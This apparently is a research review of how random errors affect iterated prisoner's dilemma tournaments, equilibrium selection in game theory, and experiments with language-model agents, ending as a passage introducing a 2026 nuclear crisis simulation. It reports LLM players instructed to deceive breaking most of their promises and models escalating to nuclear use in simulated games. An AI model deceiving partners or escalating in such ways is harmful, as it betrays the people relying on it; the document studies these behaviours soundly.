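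Match length can also reverse the rankings. In another part of their study, Glynatsi and Knight left out noise and gave each match a random chance of ending after every round. Strategies that mostly defect took the top places overall, but they no longer dominated when the chance of ending was below 10% and matches usually lasted longer. A researcher who shortened matches and added noise in the same experiment could easily attribute to noise a rise in defection caused by the shorter matches.

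### Whether forgiveness saves tit-for-tat

There is a strong case that tit-for-tat benefited from playing without noise. Two nice programs, which never defect first, each score 600 points in an error-free match however harshly they would punish a defection, so only matches against programs that were not nice could distinguish forgiving programs from unforgiving ones. With noise, every pair of programs faces apparent betrayals, and tit-for-tat handles them badly when its opponent copies its moves.

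Defenders of tit-for-tat can reply that noise requires only a small repair. Like tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat doesn't defect first, responds to defection and can return to cooperation. Axelrod made a similar suggestion in 1984, when he wrote that cooperation would often be more stable if the response were slightly weaker than the provocation. He cited a proposal that the United States move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. Wu and Axelrod's results support this reply, as do Stewart and Plotkin's, in which two generous strategies finished above tit-for-tat even without noise.

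Knight and colleagues' noisy rerun seems to contradict it. The winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, compared with a tournament average of 65% and 70% for tit-for-tat. They take this as a sign that cooperating slightly less than average helps when there is noise. But the programs were written for a noiseless tournament, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not entirely fair to the original authors. Wu and Axelrod had tried generous tit-for-tat against the same 63 programs at the same error rate, and it did well. A less cooperative program can win when few of the entrants are designed for noise, and a generous newcomer could still do better.

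The forgiving part of Hutter's program is a version of tit-for-tat that allows for accidents. It counts how often the opponent defects after the program has cooperated, and keeps cooperating unless those defections exceed the number expected from accidents by at least two standard deviations. Hutter's tests gave it the error rate in advance. After 100 cooperative moves at an error rate of 10%, accidents alone would produce about 10 defections in reply, with a standard deviation of 3, so the program forgives up to 15 and returns to tit-for-tat at 16. On its own, this strategy did better than generous and contrite tit-for-tat, especially at high error rates, but it couldn't compete with the best programs, which also exploit opponents that don't retaliate.

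The defence of tit-for-tat looks weaker still at very high error rates. In Glynatsi and Knight's list for rates below 50%, Grudger, which never forgives a defection, came fourth, and a program that always defects came 15th. When accidents are that common, cooperation is hard to maintain with anyone and leniency loses more points. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), a summary of the later version of this study, describes winning strategies as nice and reciprocal but also clever and slightly envious, which goes against two of Axelrod's four pieces of advice. The defence is therefore convincing for error rates of a few percent and opponents that mostly reciprocate, but not much beyond those conditions.

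### Agents whose rules are unknown

In these tournaments the researchers had the source code, so they could replay the same program with and without errors, against any opponents, and be sure that its rule hadn't changed. Researchers who simulate language models can't be sure of this. A model may play differently because the harness flipped some moves, because the prompt mentioned that moves could go wrong, or because it met different opponents.

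A rank is also a poor description of an agent. Tit-for-tat finished anywhere from first to below 16th in the table above, although its code was the same in every row. A researcher who knew only that an agent came 20th in a noisy contest would know very little about what it tends to do after a betrayal. The agent's response to each combination of moves would be more informative and would also allow predictions for other error rates.

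Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the 63 entrants accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores in the second tournament, and Knight and colleagues got almost the same figure when they reproduced it. This suggests that a researcher could probe a language model with a similar small panel of known programs instead of staging a whole tournament. But both calculations used matches without errors, so a panel for noisy play would need its own test. The panel also predicts only an average score, and two quite different rules can have the same average.

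Tournaments also give very little weight to how an agent treats its own copies. In a field of 240, only one of a strategy's 240 matches is against a copy, so it can win the tournament while falling into endless retaliation whenever it meets itself. Hutter considers this a serious gap, because someone may deploy many copies of a strategy or other players may imitate it. He argues that a good strategy should stay close to full cooperation with a copy of itself, with losses at most proportional to the error rate. Plain tit-for-tat fails this standard in long matches, however rare the errors.

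The hardest problem in studying an unknown agent is telling its deliberate moves from its errors, and this problem was already present in Axelrod's first tournament. Johann Joss entered a version of tit-for-tat that defects 10% of the time when its opponent has just cooperated. In one match against tit-for-tat, it did this on move 6, which set off a series of alternating defections, and again on move 25, which set off a second series. From then on both programs defected on every move, and the match ended 241 to 236. Axelrod concluded that this kind of greed is counterproductive. But after the opening move, a tit-for-tat player that accidentally defected 10% of the time when it meant to cooperate would make the same moves with the same probabilities. Axelrod knew that the defections were deliberate because he had Joss's program. A researcher studying a language model can tell the two apart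 only if the harness also logs the intended moves.

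## How small mistakes select an equilibrium in game theory

Tournaments measure how particular programs score when 1% or 10% of moves go wrong. Game theorists have mostly used errors to work out which of a game's stable outcomes would last, since many games have several. They add mistakes with a tiny probability, and the answer often depends on the details of those mistakes, even though they are so rare.

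### The trembling hand

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Each strategy has to be optimal only against what the other players actually do, so an equilibrium can include a foolish plan for a situation that never comes up.

Reinhard Selten had tried to exclude such plans in 1965, but his definition did not remove all the difficulties. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, replaced it with one based on mistakes. Suppose every player's hand trembles, so that a player makes each possible move with at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of these error-prone strategies converges to it, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' error-prone play at every step of the sequence. One suitable pattern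 of mistakes is enough, so an equilibrium fails the test only if no pattern works.

*Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) describes a small game with an equilibrium that fails. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's points come first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

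Column always does better with Left. Row then gets 2 points from either move, so Top with Left and Bottom with Left are both Nash equilibria. But if Column plays Right by mistake with probability ε, Top still earns Row 2 points, while Bottom earns 2(1 − ε). Top is better for every positive ε, so Bottom with Left fails Selten's test under any pattern of mistakes. According to 2013 lecture notes from KTH, a university in Stockholm, the perfect equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Bottom is weakly dominated because it never does better than Top and sometimes does worse.

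In repeated games, mistakes create situations that would otherwise never occur, such as a defection between two cooperators. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) study an evolving population in which every move has the same small chance of going wrong. They look for strategies that can repel an invasion of a given size by any mixture of rivals, when players care enough about the future. Strategies that never forgive cannot do this, because they earn less after a mistake and nothing else offsets the difference, even if mistakes are very rare.

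### When costlier mistakes are rarer

Van Damme and Weibull then give Column a third move, Middle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Middle always earns Column less than Left, so Column would never choose it deliberately. If Column plays Middle by mistake with probability m and Right with probability r, Top earns Row 2 − 2m and Bottom earns 2 − 2r. Row should play Top if Right is the more common mistake and Bottom if Middle is. Selten requires only that some pattern of mistakes supports an equilibrium, so both equilibria now pass his test.

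In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, Myerson (1978) proposed a stricter test called proper equilibrium. A player must make a worse mistake at most ε times as often as a less harmful one, with ε going to zero. Column loses 2 points by playing Right and only 1 by playing Middle, so Right must be far rarer and Row has to play Bottom. Row had to play Top in the smaller game, so adding a move that Column has no reason to make changes what Row must play.

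Myerson proved that every proper equilibrium is perfect and that at least one always exists. It is less clear why more harmful mistakes should be so much rarer. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, call the original thought experiment unsatisfying because it doesn't justify this assumption, and they derive a justification from the players' strategic choices. Myerson's condition compares mistakes by the same player but not mistakes by different players. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* identifies this as a gap in games with three or more players and adds restrictions that compare mistakes across players.

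In Van Damme and Weibull's model, avoiding mistakes takes effort, so players make the more harmful mistakes less often. Each player chooses a mistake probability ε, and the effort this requires lowers the player's payoff by δv(ε), which rises without limit as ε approaches zero. The player takes more care until the extra effort would outweigh the losses it prevents, which happens when −v′(ε) = loss/δ. In their example v(ε) = ε − ln ε, which gives 1/ε − 1 = loss/δ. When δ is small relative to the loss, ε is close to δ divided by the loss, so doubling the loss only about halves the mistake probability, a much weaker effect than Myerson assumed.

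This model even allows play that Selten's test rejects. In the smaller game, Row loses points by playing Bottom only if Column errs in the same round. As care takes less effort, Column errs less often, and Row's expected loss from Bottom shrinks as fast as the effort needed to avoid it, so Row never finds it worthwhile to stop playing Bottom altogether.

Anyone who writes a harness must also decide how mistakes are distributed. If the harness replaces some of Column's choices with another legal move at random, Middle and Right are equally likely, and Row has no reason to prefer Top or Bottom. If errors shift a choice by only one column, they turn Left into Middle, and Bottom is better for Row. A researcher who saw a model switch to Bottom might mistake a good response to the errors for a preference.

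### Which convention a population settles on

Selten's and Myerson's tests can't select between two conventions such as driving on the left and driving on the right. Each is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who departs from it alone is worse off, and mistakes that are rare enough never make departing worthwhile. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) went further by modelling populations in which the mistakes actually happen. Agents play the same game repeatedly, usually making the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally making a mistake. Enough mistakes close together can switch the whole population from one convention to the other.

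Suppose nine agents choose between conventions A and B in every round, and each plays against all the others. Two agents get 3 points each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Every agent intends to play the best reply to the group's choices in the previous round, and B is the better reply only if at least six agents have just chosen it. If everyone follows A, six agents must choose B by mistake in the same round to switch the group to B, because after five or fewer mistakes every agent intends to play A again. Switching the group from B to A takes only four mistakes in the same round.

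If each agent errs independently with probability ε, the chance of leaving A in a given round is about 84ε⁶ and the chance of leaving B is about 126ε⁴, because there are 84 ways to pick six agents out of nine and 126 ways to pick four. Each spell under A therefore lasts about 1.5/ε² times as long as a spell under B. This ratio grows without limit as errors become rarer, so the group spends almost all its time under A. Even at an error rate of 10%, it spends 99.2% of rounds there. Young calls an outcome selected this way stochastically stable.

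When all errors are equally likely, the result depends on how many it takes to dislodge each convention, and the hardest convention to dislodge isn't always the one that gives players the most points. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives an example with two strategies. Two players get 8 points each if both choose strategy 1 and 6 each if both choose strategy 2. If they differ, the one who chose strategy 2 gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Strategy 2 is the better reply once more than 40% of the others use it. In a large population, about 40% of agents must err to leave the 8-point convention, but about 60% must err to leave the 6-point one, so rare errors select the 6-point convention. Economists call it risk-dominant because its strategy is the better reply when the others are evenly split.

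### How the errors can reverse the choice

All of this assumes that agents err equally often under both conventions. Bergin and Lipman doubt this, especially if the "errors" are really experiments. People already earning 8 points, the most the game offers, have little reason to try something else, while people earning 6 might experiment in the hope of reaching 8.

In the nine-agent group, suppose agents err with probability ε under B but with the higher probability √ε under A. Leaving A still takes six errors, but their probability is now roughly (√ε)⁶ = ε³, while the four errors needed to leave B still have a probability of roughly ε⁴. The exponent for leaving A has dropped from six to three, which makes A easier to leave than B, so the group spends almost all its time under B as ε goes to zero.

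In Bergin and Lipman's example, agents err with probability ε^α while they are heading for the 8-point convention, and with probability ε otherwise. In a large population, mistakes select the 8-point convention if α is above 1.5, because 40% of the population erring at the lower rate is then less likely than 60% erring at the ordinary rate.

Their theorem is much more general. It applies to any process with finitely many states in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one, and it gives each state its own error rate. It has three conditions:

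- The transition probabilities change continuously with the error rates, and match those of the error-free process when all the rates are zero.
- When all the rates are positive, the process can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The error rate for a state affects only the moves out of that state.

Under these conditions, a theorist can produce any long-run pattern that the error-free process allows by choosing suitable error rates that all shrink to zero. Without errors, the nine agents stay under whichever convention they reach first, so the allowed patterns include all A, all B and any mixture of the two. The theorist can therefore get A 100%, 30% or 0% of the time. Bergin and Lipman conclude that adding small errors doesn't narrow the predictions at all unless something limits how the rates vary between states.

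The theorem relies on error rates that shrink at different speeds. If agents always err ten times as often under A as under B, the chance of leaving A is multiplied by a million, but the extra factor of ε² outweighs this once ε is small enough, and A is still selected. The table gives exact long-run figures for the nine agents.

| Error rate under A | Error rate under B | Share of rounds under A |
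|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.3% |

With error rates of 10% and 1%, which fit both the square-root rule and the tenfold rule, the group spends about 98% of its time under B. The rules give different rates only when errors become rarer. The square-root rule next gives 1% and 0.01%, and A almost disappears. The tenfold rule gives 1% and 0.1%, then 0.1% and 0.01%, and A becomes more common again.

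### Whether plausible errors restore the prediction

Van Damme and Weibull reply that the reversal needs an odd pattern of mistakes. In a symmetric game with two strategies and two conventions, a mistake always loses more points under the risk-dominant convention. In the nine-agent group, an agent that errs alone loses 3 points per opponent under A and 2 under B. If agents are more careful when they have more to lose, they will err less under A, which was already harder to leave, but the square-root rule assumes that they err more under A.

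The same argument favours the 6-point convention in Bergin and Lipman's own example, because a lone mistake there costs 6 points, against 4 under the 8-point convention. But the two sides describe different behaviour. A careless agent should err least where errors cost most, which is the 6-point convention, while an experimenting agent should experiment least where it is already doing well, which is the 8-point convention. Van Damme and Weibull model only carelessness. They also extend their result to Young's more general model, under conditions on the cost of care that make all the mistake probabilities shrink at the same speed. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) traces their result to the assumption that players focus on payoff losses, rather than the cost of care, when they choose how often to err.

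*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) gives a symmetry condition under which vanishing errors always select the risk-dominant convention when agents meet at random to play a symmetric two-strategy game. The probability of a mistake may depend on how much worse the wrong move is, but not on which move it is. An agent would break this symmetry if it mistakenly chose an option called "cooperate" more often than one called "defect" when both mistakes reduced its payoff by the same amount. For any rule that breaks the symmetry, Blume constructs a game in which vanishing errors select the other convention.

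Even sensible rules for how agents make mistakes can select different equilibria when payoffs don't come from random pairwise meetings. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) compares three such rules. In the simplest, every mistake is equally likely. In logit choice, which also underlies quantal response equilibrium, a model of error-prone play, the log-odds of a mistake fall in proportion to the payoff lost by making it. In probit choice, agents misjudge payoffs by normally distributed amounts, and when errors are rare, the log-probability of a mistake falls with the square of that loss.

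Different assumptions about mistakes can select different equilibria. Suppose that A is better by 1 point whenever more than 40% of a large population plays it, and B is better by 2 points otherwise. Leaving A takes mistakes by 60% of the population and leaving B takes mistakes by 40%, so equally likely mistakes select A. Under logit choice, mistakes that lose more points are less likely. The mistakes needed to leave A lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, averaged over the population, and those needed to leave B lose 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so logit choice selects B. Probit choice also selects B, by a larger margin.

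Sandholm proves that all such rules select the same strategy exactly when, for every possible size of advantage, that strategy leads by at least that much over a larger range of population states than its rival does. When agents meet in random pairs, the risk-dominant strategy always satisfies this condition. So in the simple games where the prediction was first made, plausible limits on errors restore it, provided the errors are mistakes rather than experiments. In other games, a researcher needs to check Sandholm's condition or know how the agents err.

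### Simulations with large, fixed error rates

Results about vanishing errors describe the very long run, and simulations stop well before that. At a uniform error rate of 1%, the nine agents would take about 830,000 rounds on average to leave B, and about 12 billion to leave A. Only about one in 4,000 runs that started under B would leave it within 200 rounds. At an error rate of 10%, 81% would leave B within 200 rounds, but only 22% within 30. The outcome of a short run with rare errors therefore depends mostly on where the group started. Sandholm argued in an earlier survey that, of three kinds of model that predict one outcome whatever the starting point, only those with local interaction are credible. When agents respond to just a few neighbours, a small cluster of errors can spread, so the population can switch without many agents erring at once.

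Constant factors also matter when error rates are fixed. Theorists can ignore a tenfold difference between error rates because it stops mattering as the rates approach zero, but a harness with rates of 10% and 1% keeps them there. In the nine-agent group, that difference is enough to move the usual convention from A to B. The warning about state-dependent errors is therefore more important for simulations than for the theory. It applies to designs such as Payne's nuclear crisis game, where the odds of an accident depend on the danger the model has reported.

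Van Damme and Weibull's reply also doesn't cover injected errors. They assume that players take more care when a mistake would do them more harm, which may be true of a language model's own slips. But a harness that flips one move in ten does so regardless of the stakes, and a researcher can give it any pattern of errors. The researcher therefore has to build the limits on errors that make the theory's predictions believable into the experiment's design, and justify them.

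The prediction can also depend on how agents learn. Sandholm finds that when agents make error-prone best replies in games with two strategies, theorists get the same prediction whether they let the errors vanish first or the population grow first. This isn't true of agents that copy one another. In one game he describes, the best move is the one that fewer others are making. Once all the imitators make the same move, they have nothing else to copy, so if errors are vanishingly rare, the population stays uniform nearly all the time. With a fixed error rate, a large enough population stays close to the mixture of moves that the payoffs favour.

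Large error rates can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose two players can each commit to a joint project or stay out. Each gets 4 points if both commit, a player who commits alone loses 20, and staying out always earns 2. Committing together is a strict equilibrium, so it passes Selten's and Myerson's tests, which consider mistakes as their probability approaches zero. (In a population, rare and equally likely errors would instead select staying out, which is risk-dominant.) But if the partner's commitment fails with probability ε, committing earns 4 − 24ε on average, which is less than 2 once ε is above 8.3%. Two players who trust each other should therefore commit at a noise rate of 5% but stay out at 10%. A model that was given the noise rate and stayed out at 10% would look distrustful in the results, although it might have committed every time without noise.

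Counting errors still works at these rates. A researcher who knows how many errors it takes to change a group's convention, and how likely each error is, can calculate how often agents following a simple rule would change conventions during the run. If language models change conventions much more often than that, the injected errors can't be the whole explanation.

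## Random action flips in contests between strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues asked language models to write whole strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. The strategies ran as computer programs, so the only errors were the ones the harness added. With 10% of moves flipped, aggressive strategies took over simulated populations more often in nearly every comparison. Most of this effect has an explanation other than noise rewarding aggression.

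### From prompt to population

The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language for each of three prompt styles. The default prompt explains the game directly. In the refined style, the model criticizes its default strategy and rewrites it. In the disguised style, the model plans for a realistic scenario that hides the game, then converts its plan into a strategy.

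GPT-4o turned all the descriptions into Python. The researchers checked the programs, fixed bugs when the intention was clear, and asked for a new strategy when it wasn't. For each model and prompt style, the 75 programs played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, with or without flips.

The next step was to simulate a population of 12 agents, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Before every match, an agent draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random. Once all the agents have met, the simulation picks one to copy, with a probability proportional to its total points, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This process, which biologists call a Moran process, repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

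Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times per condition. Balanced populations started with four agents of each attitude, and mostly aggressive ones started with eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. If attitude made no difference to points, luck would decide every run, and aggressors would take over in 33% of balanced populations and 67% of mostly aggressive ones. These percentages, which match the aggressors' starting shares, are the baseline for the results.

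### What the flips cost each attitude

The table shows average points per round under the default prompt. Each figure belongs to the attitude named first.

| Pairing | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, 10% flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
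| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.17 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.51 |

The flips themselves explain little of the loss between cooperative programs. Two players who always meant to cooperate would still average 2.89 points with 10% flips, only 0.11 below the noise-free score. Claude's cooperative programs lost 0.92 and GPT-4o's lost 0.38, so most of both losses came from how the programs responded to apparent defections. Claude's programs did worse than two tit-for-tat players, who would average 2.25 at this error rate. GPT-4o's came fairly close to the 2.74 that two players would average if they forgave a third of defections.

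Claude did much better with the disguised prompt, where its cooperative programs still earned 2.51 points from one another under noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model allowed better for accidents when it reasoned about a realistic situation.

With noise, aggressive programs did no better against any type of opponent than cooperative or neutral programs. This held for both models and all three prompts. Yet aggressive takeovers were more common with noise in 11 of the 12 comparisons between noisy and noise-free populations.

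### The same contest with newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four later models and 500 population runs per condition. This time, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences between companies may partly reflect coding skill. The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressors took over.

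| Model | Prompt | Balanced, no noise | Balanced, 10% flips | Mostly aggressive, no noise | Mostly aggressive, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| | Disguised | 5 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| | Refined | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| | Disguised | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| | Refined | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
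| | Disguised | 19 | 36 | 60 | 70 |
| | Refined | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| | Disguised | 12 | 31 | 46 | 66 |
| | Refined | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

Noise raised the rate of aggressive takeovers in all 24 comparisons, and Zúñiga Bolívar calls it a universal threat. Some increases were very large, such as from 12% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with noise, the average rates were close to the aggressive strategies' starting shares. In balanced populations the average rose from 13% to 29%, against a starting share of 33%. In mostly aggressive populations it rose from 42% to 65%, against a starting share of 67%.

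### Whether noise rewards aggression or weakens selection

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise masks aggression. When actions can flip at random, a defection after a long run of cooperation may be an accident rather than a deliberate choice. The victim then has less reason to retaliate, so a restrained aggressor can defect more without being punished. If this is the main effect, aggressors should earn more with noise than without it.

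*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which agents retaliate too much because they can't consider that an opponent meant to cooperate and defected by accident. Cooperators then lose points to one another's retaliation. Aggressors gain nothing directly, but they fall less far behind, and luck has more influence on which attitude takes over.

A standard formula for the Moran process gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose aggressors always earn r times as much as everyone else. Starting with i aggressors among N agents, their chance of taking over is

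(1 − r⁻ⁱ) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ),

or simply i/N when r = 1. In the experiments r changes as the population changes, so the next table is only a guide.

| Aggressors' points compared with others' | Takeovers from 4 of 12 | Takeovers from 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% lower | 1% | 13% |
| 20% lower | 11% | 37% |
| 5% lower | 27% | 60% |
| Equal | 33% | 67% |
| 5% higher | 40% | 73% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, aggressive agents in noise-free play started a run with payoffs 37% to 40% below those of cooperative agents, and their takeover rates were 2% and 12%. With noise, the rates were 24% and 60%. The formula would give those rates if aggressive agents' payoffs were still 5% to 7% lower. A fivefold rise in takeovers therefore doesn't require aggressive agents to have higher payoffs than cooperative ones.

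The older study also published payoffs under noise. In a balanced population of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default programs, aggressors earned 39% less than cooperators without noise and 19% less with it. The average aggressor gained only 0.05 points a round from noise, while the average cooperator lost 0.54. Nearly all of that change came from cooperators over-retaliating against each other.

The evidence for masking is stronger in GPT-4o's disguised programs. Aggressors' earnings against cooperators rose from 2.29 to 2.53 points, while the cooperators' earnings in those matches barely changed. Across a balanced population, aggressors gained about 0.20 points a round and cooperators lost 0.10. Aggressors still earned about 6% less than cooperators, because cooperative programs continued to do well with one another.

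Noise had the opposite effect on GPT-4o's default programs, reducing aggressive takeovers from 66% to 59% in mostly aggressive populations. With 100 runs per condition, a fall of 7 points could easily be due to chance, but the payoffs also suggest a possible reason. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) warns that aggression by these programs could sustain itself, because an aggressor earned more against another aggressor (1.81 points) than a cooperator did (1.55). With noise, the aggressor earned less (1.52) than the cooperator (1.69). At the start of a run, aggressors and cooperators earned exactly the same without noise, but aggressors earned 9% less with it.

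Population size also matters a great deal. Aggressors who are always 5% behind have a 60% chance of taking over when they start as 8 of 12 agents. If they start as 80 of 120, the formula gives them a 13% chance, because luck averages out in a larger group. The 60% figures in the noisy column therefore depend on using 12 agents as well as on the 10% flips, and they are a poor guide to systems with hundreds of agents.

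### Results above the starting shares

Weaker selection can bring takeovers up to the starting share but not beyond it. Three rows of the 2026 table go beyond it in both kinds of population: Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised and refined prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the disguised prompt. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts only two rows above 67%, omitting the 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

With 500 runs, the standard error around either starting share is about 2 percentage points. The 40% and 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's disguised programs, and the 73% for its refined ones, are at least three standard errors above the starting share, which is hard to attribute to chance. The two 36% results and the 70% result are within two standard errors and could be chance.

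These three rows are also the only ones of the 12 in which, even without noise, an aggressive program earned more against aggressors than a cooperative program did. Among Gemini 2.5 Flash's disguised programs, the aggressive one earned 1.29 and the cooperative one 0.99. Without noise, cooperators could make up for this with what they earned from one another. If flips reduced those earnings, the aggressors would keep their advantage.

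That explanation is plausible but unproven. In the older study, the default programs of both models had the same property, and noise removed it from both. Zúñiga Bolívar reports payoffs only for matches without noise, so it isn't clear which way noise shifted them for the Gemini models. The formula suggests that an advantage of roughly 2% to 5% would be enough to produce most of the excess. An advantage that small would matter much more in a large population, where aggressors who were 5% ahead and started as two-thirds of the total would win almost every run.

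For most rows, noise mainly removed the disadvantage of being aggressive. The exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Flash's disguised and refined programs, where the flips probably left aggressors better off than their rivals.

### What the models knew about the errors

These comparisons would all be cleaner if the same programs had played with and without flips, but they probably didn't, at least in the 2026 study. According to a correction to the paper, some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets of strategies and the corresponding "noise-aware libraries" were incomplete, and Zúñiga Bolívar had the model write them again. The models therefore seem to have written separate strategies for the noisy games, knowing that moves could be flipped.

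Willis and colleagues don't state whether their prompts mentioned noise. Zúñiga Bolívar describes the later protocol as identical to theirs, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they did. The answer affects how to interpret Willis and colleagues' remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with noise. Its unforgiving strategies were a reasonable choice for the game described to it if the prompts didn't mention errors, but a poor response if they did.

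If the strategies did differ, the rise in takeovers reflects both the flips and the warning. A model warned about accidents might write more forgiving cooperative strategies, or aggressive ones that defect in ways that look accidental. Running each set of programs with and without flips would separate these effects without calling the models again.

The results also depend on which programs the models happened to write. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of 75 programs for each model and prompt in each condition. The standard errors above cover the randomness of the 500 population runs but not the variation between sets of programs, so even the Gemini exceptions might not recur with another set.

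### Two generations of Claude

Zúñiga Bolívar expected newer models to cope better with noise, especially Claude, because its predecessor had trouble with flipped moves. The measure was how much noise reduced cooperative takeovers in balanced populations. Averaged over the three prompts, the reduction was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The difference isn't statistically significant. The older figures come from only 100 runs per condition, and Zúñiga Bolívar estimates that the gap of about 7 points has a standard error of about 7.8. Rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the new harness would have given a fairer comparison, but Zúñiga Bolívar decided against it because adding an experiment to settle one result would have departed from the preregistered plan.

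The measure also leaves out much of the change. Under the default prompt, cooperative takeovers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 9 points and neutral takeovers fell by 13, while aggressive takeovers rose by the full 22. The neutral programs behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. The newer Claude looks more sensitive to noise when judged by aggressive takeovers, which rose by an average of 17 points, against 12 for the older one. That gap could also be due to chance, so the data don't support a claim that Claude improved or declined.

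### Models that choose every move

A written strategy shows how a model plans for betrayal, which may differ from how it responds to an actual betrayal. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models choose each move and found that GPT-4's play changed when it received more information about its opponent. A warning about errors is information of that kind, so it could change behaviour even if no moves were flipped.

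Tirapongprasert and colleagues combined such a warning with real flips in their 2026 experiment with Gemma. After mutual defection, a Gemma player with a neutral persona returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. Generous tit-for-tat would do so a third of the time. If the 9% counts intended moves, random flips, at a rate of 10%, would have produced slightly more of the cooperative moves after mutual defection than Gemma's choices did.

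Some breakdowns in these games have causes other than accidents. In one example without messages, two neutral players cooperated until one deliberately defected in round 6 to test the other, calling it a "calculated risk". They then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 had settled into defecting for the rest of the game. In an example with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated again in round 18.

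Messages also gave dishonest players a way to exploit the uncertainty. Players instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, but they gained little from this in the prisoner's dilemma because their partners could stop cooperating. When the researchers used the measured payoffs to simulate selection between personas, deceptive players died out if messages were allowed. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the resampled payoff tables. This is some evidence against masking as a lasting advantage, at least when players can talk, but without runs that had no flips, we can't tell how much the flips helped the deceivers.

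Models can also differ in aggression without any flips. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments between classic strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, varying the chance that a match would end after each round. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Google's models were more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative in these tournaments too. This agreement makes it less likely that the noise design alone explains Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggression in the strategy contests.

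Error rates aren't directly comparable between experiments where a language model writes a program to play and those where it chooses each move itself. A program follows its rule exactly, so flipping 10% of its actions makes it depart from the rule on 10% of moves, but a model choosing each move also makes departures of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano do so on about 21% of moves, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* concludes that comparing them fairly with standard strategies requires a noise rate of 20%. Adding 10% flips to such a model would raise its departures to about 27% of moves.

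## One-way accidents in the 2026 nuclear crisis simulation

Random flips in both directions mostly made aggressive and cooperative programs perform more alike, but one-way errors can produce an extreme action that no player chose. This happened in the most widely reported crisis simulation of 2026, in which Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. News outlets reported that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The games also included three full-scale nuclear attacks, two of them caused by a random accident rule.

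### Twenty-one games and a ladder of thirty options

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One player led State Alpha, which had better technology and more warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. Alpha was the aggressor in every game.

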